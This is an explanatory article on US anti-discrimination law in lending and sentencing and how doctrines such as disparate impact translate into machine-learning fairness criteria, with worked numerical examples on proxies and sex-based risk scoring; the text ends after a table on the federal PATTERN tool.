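# Disparate Impact and Protected Attributes in Credit and Criminal-Justice Law, and Their Translation into Machine-Learning Fairness Criteria

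## Discrimination claims and scoring models

Disparate treatment and disparate impact are the two main theories of discrimination in United States law. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, openly or through a pretext. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that a given law forbids or restricts as a basis for decisions. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The claimant need not prove that anyone intended the harm.

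An employer who tells a candidate that she lost the job because she is a woman has committed the plainest form of disparate treatment. Most employers give another reason, and the candidate then has to show that it is a pretext. Disparate impact can apply even when the employer has no discriminatory motive. For example, a warehouse may hire only people over six feet tall so that its workers can reach the shelves, but this rule will still exclude far more women than men.

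Lawyers developed both theories for decisions that people made. Banks and courts now use statistical models in many of those decisions. Machine-learning researchers have tried to express the absence of discrimination as formulas that anyone with the data can check. Researchers in educational testing had already proposed such formulas in the 1960s.

### Griggs and the statutes

Disparate impact entered American law through a dispute at Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, which had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965 the company openly kept its Black employees in the Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect on 2 July 1965. The company gave up the open restriction that year but began requiring a high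 school diploma from anyone who wanted to move out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also added two standard aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work in any other department. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests alone would have screened out about half of them.

Duke Power's diploma and test requirements did not mention race, but they excluded Black candidates at much higher rates. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The court of appeals upheld the requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). It held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair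 in form, but discriminatory in operation", even when the employer means well, unless the employer can show that they are related to the job. Duke Power had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance, and white employees who met neither requirement were doing their jobs well and were promoted roughly in proportion to their numbers.

In Griggs v. Duke Power, the Court wrote that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and had not told employers to prefer less qualified people because of their origins. Duke Power's diploma rule would have been lawful, with the same effect on Black workers, if the company had shown that the jobs needed a diploma. An unequal effect is therefore enough to bring a claim but not to decide it, a limit that is easily lost when the ruling is translated into a fairness criterion. Under the sequence Congress wrote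 into Title VII in 1991, the employer may justify the practice, and the worker may answer that a less discriminatory one would serve as well.

Legal scholars give two accounts of the purpose of disparate impact doctrine, and the facts of *Griggs* fit both. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the doctrine as a way to detect well-hidden intent by looking at effects, which are easier to observe. The employer in *Griggs* introduced its tests on the day a civil rights law took effect, which invites that suspicion. The chapter also describes a concern with distributive justice, meaning the reduction of inequalities that people have done nothing to deserve. The Court suggested this purpose too when it traced the gap in test results to the inferior education that Black workers had received in segregated schools.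 The choice of purpose affects any formula for disparate impact, because a plainly innocent motive should settle the matter if the aim is to detect hidden intent, but not if it is to remedy inherited disadvantage.

Neither theory applies to decisions in general, because US law regulates discrimination only in particular fields, such as credit, housing, employment and education, with a separate statute or group of statutes for each. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, therefore call discrimination domain-specific. Congress legislated where exclusion had done the most to subordinate groups and where the Constitution gave it power to act. The protected attributes therefore differ from statute to statute. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which governs organisations that receive federal money, covers race, colour and national origin but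 not sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending, first covered sex and marital status and later added race, age and receipt of public assistance. There are also gaps between the regulated fields. For example, ride-hailing companies can dismiss drivers because of passengers' ratings, which may be biased, without liability under Title VII.

Disparate impact applies under fewer laws than disparate treatment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), Title VII allows disparate-impact claims, and courts and agencies have also accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and ECOA. Congress expressly excluded them from the law on genetic information, and the Supreme Court has held that private plaintiffs cannot bring them under Title VI. The textbook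 chapter's statement that both doctrines exist in all six of the fields it surveys is therefore too broad.

Whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims is now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the Act's regulations, removed disparate impact from them effective 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's reading of the Act, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

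In criminal justice, bail and sentencing decisions are acts of government and are usually challenged under the Constitution, where a discrimination claim must allege intent. The same model with the same gap between groups could therefore face a disparate-impact claim when used for mortgage lending but not when used for bail or sentencing.

### From score to decision

A scoring model converts the facts a decision-maker has about a person, called inputs, into a score. The inputs are income, debts and credit history for a borrower, and age and criminal record for a defendant. The developer chooses an outcome to predict, such as loan default or rearrest, and fits the model to past cases in which both the inputs and the outcome are recorded. The model then scores new people. A model that predicts reoffending or failure to appear in court is called a risk assessment tool.

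Ideally, the score equals the share of people with the same inputs who will have the outcome. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) write this true risk as r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), where X is the inputs and Y = 1 means a default. Real scores only approximate this risk, and some are just ranks from 1 to 10. Even a perfect score describes a group of similar people. If 100 applicants each have a 10% risk, about ten will default, but the score does not show which ones.

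To make decisions from a score, someone must set a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. The choice depends on how they weigh the gains and losses from each outcome. Suppose that a repaid loan earns a lender one dollar and a default costs it four. At default risk r, the lender expects to gain (1 − r) − 4r, or 1 − 5r, so lending pays as long as the risk is below 20%. Two lenders can buy the same model and refuse different people because defaults cost one of them more. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the same reasoning to defendants awaiting trial. They show that if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining a person, a judge should detain those whose risk is at least 50%.

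Discrimination can enter at any of these stages, including the choice of outcome. Hardt and Recht imagine an employer who knows exactly how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years and hires everyone above a set number. The rule looks neutral, but it penalises applicants who will take the parental leave the company offers. A more accurate model would not help, because the problem is the outcome the employer chose to predict.

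Once there is a threshold, each person falls into one of four cells. For a loan they are these:

| Decision | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (flagged as low risk) | True negative | False negative |
| Refused (flagged as high risk) | False positive | True positive |

"Positive" here means that the model flags a person as high risk, which is unfavorable to that person. Papers on hiring tend to use the word for a favorable outcome, such as getting the job. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook on fairness, call this reversal a frequent source of confusion. In a bail hearing, a false positive is someone the judge detains who would not have committed a crime if released. A false negative is someone the judge releases who then reoffends.

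The four counts support two comparisons. The "would repay" column gives the false positive rate, which is the share of applicants refused among those who would have repaid. The "refused" row gives the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Both figures use the same false positives, but the first compares them with accepted applicants who would have repaid, and the second with refused applicants who would have defaulted. In practice, the lender has to estimate the bottom row because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

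The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, whatever the decision. For loans, it is the share of the group that would default. Base rates can reflect how an outcome is recorded as well as how people behave. As Hardt and Recht point out, a rearrest rate depends partly on where the police patrol, so a more heavily policed group will show a higher rate for the same conduct.

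### Two groups of loan applicants

Suppose a lender's model sorts 1,000 loan applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B into a low-risk band and a high-risk band. In both groups, 10% of applicants in the low-risk band and 40% in the high-risk band would default if given a loan. The groups differ only in how their applicants are divided between the bands. A has 800 in the low-risk band and 200 in the high-risk band, while B has 500 in each.

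The lender approves everyone in the low band and refuses everyone in the high band. Any threshold between 10% and 40%, including the 20% break-even point worked out above, leads to those decisions. The lender never sees an applicant's group.

| Group | Low-band applicants | Defaults among them | High-band applicants | Defaults among them | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 200 | 80 | 16% |
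| B | 500 | 50 | 500 | 200 | 25% |

Group A has 160 defaults in 1,000 applicants, a base rate of 16%. Group B has 250, a base rate of 25%.

### Legal questions and statistical criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for judging a model like this one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan group them into three families, which *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) still uses. Independence, best known in the form of statistical parity, compares how often each group gets a given decision. Separation, which includes equalized odds, compares error rates across groups. Sufficiency, which is close to calibration, compares outcomes across groups for people with the same score or decision. A further criterion, blindness, restricts only the model's inputs, which may not include the protected attribute. Legal scholars call this anti-classification.

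Much of this research borrows legal terms. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, observe that researchers often equate disparate treatment with the use of protected variables, and disparate impact with unequal outcomes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan list "disparate impact" among the names researchers use for statistical parity. Corbett-Davies and Goel draw the link more carefully, arguing that applying one threshold to accurate risk estimates rules out unjustified disparate impact, provided that the costs and benefits of a decision are the same for everyone.

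Others reject the borrowing. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) argues that the definitions often misunderstand the legal concepts behind them. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) objects to treating one numerical rule of thumb from employment guidelines as the whole doctrine. *Griggs* already gives some reason for doubt, since the Court considered the reason for a gap as well as the gap itself, and a comparison of approval rates doesn't show why they differ. The pairings below are therefore claims to test, and some are much weaker than others.

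| Legal question | Criterion often said to match it | What the criterion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decision depend on a protected attribute? | Blindness | People who differ only in that attribute get the same decision |
| Does a neutral rule fall harder on one group? | Statistical parity | Groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates |
| Is the gap large enough to count? | Adverse impact ratio of at least 80% | A group's rate of favourable decisions is at least four-fifths of the best-treated group's rate |
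| Does one group bear more of the mistakes? | Equalized odds | False positive and false negative rates are equal across groups |
| Does a difference in risk justify the gap? | Calibration, with one threshold for everyone | A given score means the same observed risk in every group |
| Would another practice serve the same purpose with less harm? | Comparison with other models | No equally accurate model has a smaller gap |

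## Disparate treatment by race or ethnicity, and variables that stand in for them

To assess disparate treatment, courts and regulators look beyond a model's inputs to what the people behind a decision did and why. The first pairing in that table instead equates the absence of disparate treatment with blindness, on the reasoning that a model's decisions cannot depend on a protected attribute it never receives. Lenders and developers of risk assessment tools generally leave race out already, so under that definition hardly any of them could be liable for treating people differently by race.

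### Race and age in lending decisions

Since 1976 ECOA has covered race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith use of rights under federal consumer credit law. This list is from *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that removed disparate impact from the Act's regulations. The list does not name ethnicity, so a Hispanic applicant would normally claim under national origin or race.

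Regulation B, which implements the Act, forbids lenders to consider a protected attribute in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, with a few exceptions. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* extends the ban to every aspect of a credit transaction for race, colour, religion, national origin and sex, and also applies it to an applicant's decision not to state their race. The Federal Reserve's parallel regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, defines discrimination as treating an applicant less favourably than others, so a lender can discriminate without any hostility.

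Open use of the attribute is the easiest kind of disparate treatment to prove. It still happens in software, where anyone who can read the code can see the rule. One of the 15 enforcement actions that Chien and colleagues reviewed was against the tutoring company iTutor, which settled allegations that its recruiting system rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

When a lender has no written rule that discriminates, claimants compare how it treated similar applicants. The federal lending regulators gave an example in their joint Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending (1994). A white couple applies for a car loan, and the lender finds a court judgment on their credit report. It asks the couple about the judgment, learns that it is no longer valid, and approves the loan. When a minority couple applies with a similar problem on their report, the lender rejects them without giving them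 a chance to explain. The lender never mentioned race, but it helped only the white couple.

Applicants can also argue that the lender's explanation is a pretext. Courts often borrow a three-step test from the employment case *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant shows that they belong to a protected group, were qualified, and were refused in suspicious circumstances. The lender then gives a lawful reason, and the applicant tries to show that the reason is false. For instance, if the lender cites the applicant's short time in their job, the applicant may find that it approved white borrowers who had been in their jobs for less time.

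A fixed scoring model gives the same score to any two people with the same inputs, so comparing applicants reveals nothing about the model. It can still reveal a lot about how staff treat applicants, since they may override a refusal, accept late documents or help someone correct a record. A gap in approval rates is weaker evidence. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that statistics alone cannot establish disparate treatment in any individual decision. Lenders' groups asked the CFPB to write into its 2026 rule that a statistical imbalance is never enough by itself. The CFPB declined, leaving courts to decide what evidence is enough to start a case.

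The Act itself lets a lender use age, unlike race, in a credit scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Broadly, the lender must build the system from data on past applicants, use accepted statistical methods, and check periodically that it still predicts. The system must also score the age of applicants who are 62 or over at least as favourably as that of younger ones. If the most favoured age band below 62 earns 30 points, applicants aged 62 or over must get at least 30, even if the lender's data show more defaults among older borrowers.

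This rule translates almost directly into mathematics. If p(b) is the number of points for age band b, the rule requires p(62 and over) ≥ p(b) for every younger band. It is harder to translate for a machine-learning model in which the effect of age depends on income or debt, because age then has no single number of points to compare. A lender could also hide an age score by sorting applicants by age and giving each group its own scorecard. Under Regulation B, a separate card for a narrow age band that includes elderly applicants counts as scoring their age, but using one card for people in their twenties and another for everyone older does not.

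Loan officers who judge applications by hand have less freedom to consider age. They may not refuse someone for being 60, but they may ask whether a borrower close to retirement will have enough income to repay. An elderly applicant who cannot get a 30-year mortgage with 5% down might get one with a larger down payment. Lenders have no comparable exception for race, even if using it would improve their predictions.

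### Race in sentencing

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment is the main limit on the use of race in sentencing. It binds the states, and courts apply the same guarantee to the federal government through the Fifth Amendment. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding form of heightened scrutiny. The government must show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

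Few uses of race survive this test. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions programmes, which Corbett-Davies and Goel had cited in 2018 as an example of a use that did. More accurate prediction is not among the compelling interests that the Court's precedents had accepted outside higher education. The Court listed only two: remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination, and avoiding imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

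The Supreme Court has not ruled on a risk assessment tool with race as an input. The nearest case is *Buck v. Davis* (2017), which concerned a human expert. A Texas jury could sentence Duane Buck to death only if it found that he was likely to commit further violence. His own lawyer called a psychologist whose report listed Buck's race as a factor that increased the risk. The Court ruled for Buck, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are." Formally, the decision was about the lawyer's incompetence in presenting the evidence, so the Court did not apply strict scrutiny to a prediction. The decision would still make it harder to defend the use of race as an input to a risk assessment tool.

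A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 994(d), also requires the US Sentencing Commission to make the federal sentencing guidelines "entirely neutral" as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. The guidelines produce a sentencing range for each case. Judges had to follow that range, with limited exceptions, until *United States v. Booker* (2005) made it advisory.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission now addresses neutrality in §1A1.1 of the manual, where it states that it has kept the calculation of the guideline range neutral on the five characteristics in the statute. Older accounts of this rule usually cite guideline §5H1.10, a policy statement that race, sex, national origin, creed, religion and socio-economic status "are not relevant in the determination of a sentence". The Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) explains that Amendment 836 removed the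 policy statements on personal characteristics, including §5H1.10, effective 1 November 2025.

The new wording covers less. The Commission notes in its *Simplification Summary Chart* (2025) that the limits in section 994 bind the Commission and "do not apply to the sentencing court", which may consider a very wide range of information about a defendant. The Constitution still forbids judges to sentence by race. The deletion may matter more for socioeconomic status, which the old statement also excluded and which does not trigger strict scrutiny. The Commission says it intended no change in outcomes.

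### Blindness as a formula

Corbett-Davies and Goel give blindness a precise form. They divide a person's recorded facts x into a protected part, x_p, and an unprotected part, x_u. A decision rule d is blind if

d(x) = d(x′) for all x and x′ such that x_u = x′_u.

Two people who differ only in race must get the same decision. An auditor can test this by changing the race field in each file and running the model again. A model with no race field passes this test automatically.

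Such a model can still be used to discriminate deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants and so scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. The bank then refuses creditworthy people in high-risk areas, many of them from the group it wanted to exclude. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, yet the model satisfies the formula. A developer could also build twenty blind models and choose the one that refuses the most Black applicants, and no test of the chosen model would reveal the intent behind the choice.

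A decision-maker can also use race without ill will. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone uses group membership to predict a result they have an ordinary reason to care about, such as profit. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* notes that this is generally unlawful even when it is profitable. A lender that added race to its model purely for accuracy would still be committing disparate treatment, because it would intend to treat people differently by race.

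Blindness is therefore a reasonable translation of one narrow rule, the ban on openly using race in scoring. Openly using race in a score is strong evidence against a lender, but leaving it out is only weak evidence in the lender's favour.

### How permitted variables reveal race

A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected attribute. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a lending model that does not use race but rejects applicants who attended a particular high school. Several proxies together can predict the protected attribute much more accurately than a single one, which may be only weakly related to it.

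Suppose that 2,000 of a lender's 10,000 applicants are Black. The lender records whether each applicant lives in a certain district, whether they attended one of certain schools, and whether their first loan came from a finance company instead of a bank. Among Black applicants, 60% live in the district, 50% attended one of the schools, and 40% got their first loan from a finance company. Among the other applicants, each figure is 20%. Suppose also that, within each of the two groups, the three facts are unrelated to one another.

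| Fact on file | Black applicants | Other applicants | Share who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district | 1,200 | 1,600 | 43% |
| Attended one of the schools | 1,000 | 1,600 | 38% |
| First loan from a finance company | 800 | 1,600 | 33% |
| All three | 240 | 64 | 79% |

None of the three facts alone makes it more likely than not that an applicant is Black, but together they make it 79% likely. Fewer than 6% of applicants with none of the three are Black. Real variables overlap, as when people go to school near home, so each additional one reveals less than it does in this example, but lenders may have hundreds of them.

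A model trained to predict default may be able to guess race, but it will use the guess only if race is still associated with default after the model has accounted for its other inputs. Suppose living in the district adds 3 percentage points to anyone's risk of default, and Black applicants have a risk 5 points higher than others wherever they live, because they have less family wealth to fall back on. Suppose also that the lender has no data on wealth.

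In the district, 43% of applicants are Black, compared with 11% elsewhere, a difference of 32 points. A model with the district as its only input will therefore estimate the district's effect as 3 + (0.32 × 5), or about 4.6 points. The extra 1.6 points arise because the district partly stands in for race, and race for wealth. The model adds them to the risk of every resident, including the 1,600 who are not Black. Nobody chose this result, and removing the race field could not have prevented it. Including data on family wealth could have, because the district would then no longer stand in for race or wealth.

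*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) draws a similar distinction, borrowed from Michael Tschantz, between proxy capacity and proxy use. Roughly, a variable has proxy capacity if it is associated with the protected attribute, and proxy use occurs when a decision relies on that variable. Almost any useful financial variable has some proxy capacity, so banning variables for capacity alone would leave lenders with very few.

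### When a proxy becomes unlawful

The statistical definition of a proxy does not depend on intent. In US legal writing, "proxy discrimination" originally meant deliberately choosing a stand-in because it was associated with a protected group. The CFPB's 2026 official interpretation of Regulation B returns to that older meaning. Facially neutral criteria now violate the rule only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics.

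Under that wording, the variable must work as a stand-in, and someone must have intended it to favour or harm a group. A statistician can test only the first condition. The district in the example above meets only the first, but it would meet both if a lender had chosen it to keep Black borrowers out. Because the wording includes "advantaging", it also covers a lender that picks a variable in order to approve more Black applicants.

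An intermediate case is a lender that learns from its own tests that a variable correlates with race and keeps it because it predicts default. On a natural reading of the interpretation, knowing about the effect is not the same as intending it. A claimant would answer that the knowledge is evidence of intent, especially if another variable would have predicted default just as well. Fagan, writing before the rule, found no clear legal test for proxies of this kind, and the new wording does not provide one for the hard cases.

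Consumer groups told the CFPB that intent is especially difficult to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The agency replied that neutral policies would remain unlawful if they were "proxies or pretexts" for discrimination. A lender's conduct can sometimes prove intent, as in reverse redlining, where a lender aims unfair or predatory loans at a protected group. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), explains that a company's choice to open branches with unusually bad terms in mainly minority areas is evidence of targeting. A developer who lets an algorithm choose among hundreds of variables leaves far less evidence of intent.

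Scholars disagree about whether intent should matter so much. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) reports one argument for judging proxies by their results, since they can produce exactly the outcomes that a ban on discrimination was meant to prevent. It also draws on the work of Alexander and Cole for another view, that deliberate and accidental proxies differ morally and auditors should concentrate on the deliberate ones. The first argument is stronger for an applicant who has been refused a loan, since the refusal harms her equally whether or not the proxy was deliberate. But it is an argument for disparate-impact liability, which the 2026 rule rejects for ECOA.

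### Machine learning and mortgage default

Data can partly answer how much of the inequality in a blind model comes from reconstructing race. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied this question using more than nine million US mortgages granted between 2009 and 2013. They matched borrowers' race and ethnicity to their repayment records and predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years.

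One study compared logistic regression, a standard method that combines inputs in a fairly rigid way, with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and can find irregular patterns. The random forest predicted default more accurately. Compared with logistic regression, it raised some borrowers' predicted risk and lowered others', and Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to see theirs fall.

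The researchers then put both methods into a simple model of a competitive mortgage market. With the random forest, slightly more people got loans and gaps in approval between groups narrowed a little, but gaps in interest rates widened. Rates also became more spread out within each group, and the increase was about twice as large among Black and Hispanic borrowers as among white non-Hispanic borrowers.

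Two mechanisms could explain these changes. The random forest might be better at inferring race from the permitted inputs, which the researchers call triangulation. Or it might be more flexible, and so better at capturing how those inputs relate to default for everyone. For instance, default risk may climb steeply at the lowest incomes. A rigid model smooths out that climb and understates the risk of the poorest borrowers. A flexible model corrects this error, which raises predicted risk most for groups with more members at the lowest incomes, even if the model infers nothing about race.

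To separate triangulation from flexibility, Fuster and colleagues also gave the models race as an input. If the random forest's advantage came mainly from triangulation, adding race should have let logistic regression catch up. But logistic regression improved little, and the random forest kept most of its advantage. The researchers attribute the changes primarily to flexibility.

The data cover only approved loans from years when lenders were cautious, so the balance could be different among people whom lenders refused. Still, most of the change came from more accurate use of ordinary financial facts, which weakens the idea that removing proxies would make a blind model's effects equal. Under an intent rule, an applicant harmed in this way would have no claim unless someone had chosen the model for its racial effect.

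### Changing race in a causal model

Lawyers often put disparate treatment as a counterfactual question: would this person have got the loan if they had been white? In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court required claimants to prove exactly this kind of causation under section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866 that bars racial discrimination in contracts. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) turned the question into a fairness criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative race a′,

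Pr(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

A is the person's race and X is the other recorded facts. The arrow means setting race to a given value in a causal model, which is a diagram with equations for what affects what. The analyst first uses the person's actual record to estimate the background causes that race does not affect. She then changes race in the model and works out what the rest of the record would have been. Finally, she scores the altered record and checks whether the prediction has stayed the same.

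If segregation is part of the reason a Black applicant lives in the district from the earlier example, changing her race in the causal model may also change her address. A blind model that scores the district can then give her a different result, and so fail the test. The surest way to pass is to use only inputs that race does not affect. American lending may have almost no such inputs, since race plausibly affects income, savings and credit history.

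The criterion is therefore much stricter than the law of disparate treatment. A court compares the applicant with a white applicant who has the same income and credit history, while Kusner and colleagues let those facts change along with race. That makes their criterion closer to disparate impact, but it gives the lender no chance to justify the rule. It also depends on a causal diagram that data cannot fully confirm, so two experts could draw different diagrams and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

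A deeper objection is that race can't be a cause in this sense. The statistician Paul Holland (1986) argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that a cause must be something one could change, at least in principle, which he summarized as "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign a person a different race at birth and observe the result. Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) goes further in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, arguing that race consists partly of the social position that comes with it. On her view, anyone who imagines switching a person's race while holding everything else about them constant misunderstands what race is.

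The usual reply is to change what a decision-maker believes about a person's race. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, assigning the names at random. Résumés with names common among white people drew about 50% more calls from employers than those with names common among Black people. A name may also suggest social class, so the experiment does not isolate race perfectly. But it requires no theory of how an applicant's life would have differed had they been of another race, and it tests something very close to what a court wants to know about a loan officer.

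The reply works less well for a scoring model. If the model has no field for race or name, there is no belief about race for an experimenter to change, and changing the address instead brings back the problem of which facts should change with race. But the people who built the model did have beliefs, so a court can ask whether they would have kept the district as an input if it had led to white applicants being denied loans instead. It can look for the answer in their emails, test results and testimony.

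## Sex as a model input in lending and in sentencing

A lender in the United States may not use sex to predict default, but the federal prison system and several states use it to predict reoffending. In both fields, researchers have found that women are often less risky than men with the same record, so a model that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk. Papers on fairness often use A to represent the protected attribute, whether race or sex. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, objects that this hides legal differences. US courts apply strict scrutiny when a government uses race, and a less demanding test when it uses sex.

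### The ban in lending

When Congress passed ECOA in 1974, lenders often ignored some or all of a wife's wages because they assumed she would leave work to have children. Regulation B now forbids lenders to use statistics, even accurate ones, about how likely any category of people is to have children and lose income as a result.

Lenders must also judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, so they may not award points for being married. They may ask about marital status in some cases, for example in states where spouses jointly own most of what they earn, because a spouse's rights can affect what the lender could recover after a default.

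The best-known complaint about sex and credit scoring concerned the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs managed. In November 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that the card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation. Goldman replied that it did not consider gender, which MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) called "precisely the problem".

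The department announced in 2021 that it had found no violation of fair lending law. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* attributes this to the absence of gender data, but the department had also analysed outcomes for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful disparate impact. Spouses who share money can still have very different credit records, for instance if one is only an authorised user of the other's card.

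### Loans with and without gender data

*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulates what happens when the law keeps gender out of a lender's model. It trains models on a large public dataset of consumer loans from Home Credit, an international lender, under three sets of rules. Under the first, as in Singapore, the lender may collect gender and use it as an input. Under the second, as in Canada and the EU, it may collect gender but not use it in individual decisions. Under the third, as in the United States, it may do neither.

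Banning gender as a model input made discrimination nearly 2.8 times as large and reduced profit by about 0.25%. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing men's and women's positive predictive values, meaning the share of approved applicants who repay, so the result does not mean that women's approval rate fell by a factor of 2.8. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender is probably refusing some women who are as safe as men it accepts, and losing the profit it would have made on loans to them.

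INSEAD Knowledge illustrates the mechanism with work experience. Suppose a woman with three years of experience is as likely to repay as a man with five, and both are safe enough for a loan, but a man with three years is not. A model that uses gender approves the first two and rejects the third. A gender-blind model treats all applicants with three years of experience alike, and because most past borrowers with that much experience were men, it rejects them all, including the woman.

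Kelley and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the gap without using an applicant's recorded gender in the decision. Adding women to the training data, or removing men, makes the average applicant with three years of experience look safer to the model. More women get loans, but so do the riskier men, which can reduce profit. Using a second model to predict gender from the other variables, with up to 91% accuracy, cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. A US lender that used those predictions in its decisions would be deliberately relying on a proxy for sex.

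*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in real US loans. The study examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019, inferring borrowers' gender from their first names. The annual return was 9.1% on women's loans and 8.3% on men's, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. Caution about risky borrowers can't explain the gap, because the platform aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers, and men were the riskier group.

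The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a model from the same inputs, without race or gender. It was accurate for men but slightly overestimated women's risk. Adding race and gender corrected the error. In a simulation, women's approval rate rose by 1.5 percentage points and men's fell by 0.5, while men's average interest rate rose by 0.3 points.

These effects are modest, and a more accurate model does not always help the group the law is meant to protect. The blind model underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so the same correction cut their approval rate by 3 percentage points.

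### Why risk assessment tools use sex

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which does not include sex as an input, to decide who needs intensive services and what those services should address. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 article in which Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested the PCRA on 14,310 federal offenders. It predicted new arrests well for both sexes, but at a given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to have a new arrest and 2.27 times as likely to have one for a violent crime. In the band that the PCRA labels "moderate", the risk of reoffending was 52% for men and 37% for women.

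A blind tool has to give everyone in that band the same estimate. If nine in ten of them are men, the estimate will be (0.9 × 52) + (0.1 × 37), or 50.5%. That is 1.5 points too low for the men and 13.5 points too high for the women, because the average mostly reflects the larger group. An agency that closely supervised everyone with an estimate above 45% would include all the women in the band, even though their actual risk is 37%.

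Skeem and colleagues recommend interpreting PCRA scores differently for men and women. They do not recommend this for race, because earlier work found that a given score indicated roughly the same risk for Black and white offenders. They argue that treating race and sex as the same problem and excluding both can do harm.

A developer can include sex as an input to a tool, most simply by adding a fixed number of points to every man's score. The California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) uses sex, age and criminal record to estimate the chance of a felony arrest within three years of release.

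A developer can also build separate scales for men and women, so that a past conviction or a completed training course counts more for one sex than the other. The federal Bureau of Prisons does this in PATTERN, the risk assessment tool it adopted under the First Step Act of 2018. PATTERN has four scales because each sex has separate scales for general and violent reoffending. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) applied them retrospectively to 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019.

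| Outcome or classification | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest or return to federal custody within three years | 46.8% | 31.4% |
| New arrest for violence within three years | 18.9% | 5.5% |
| Minimum or low risk on the general scale at last assessment | 52.0% | 81.2% |
| Minimum or low risk on the violence scale at last assessment | 54.4% | 92.5% |

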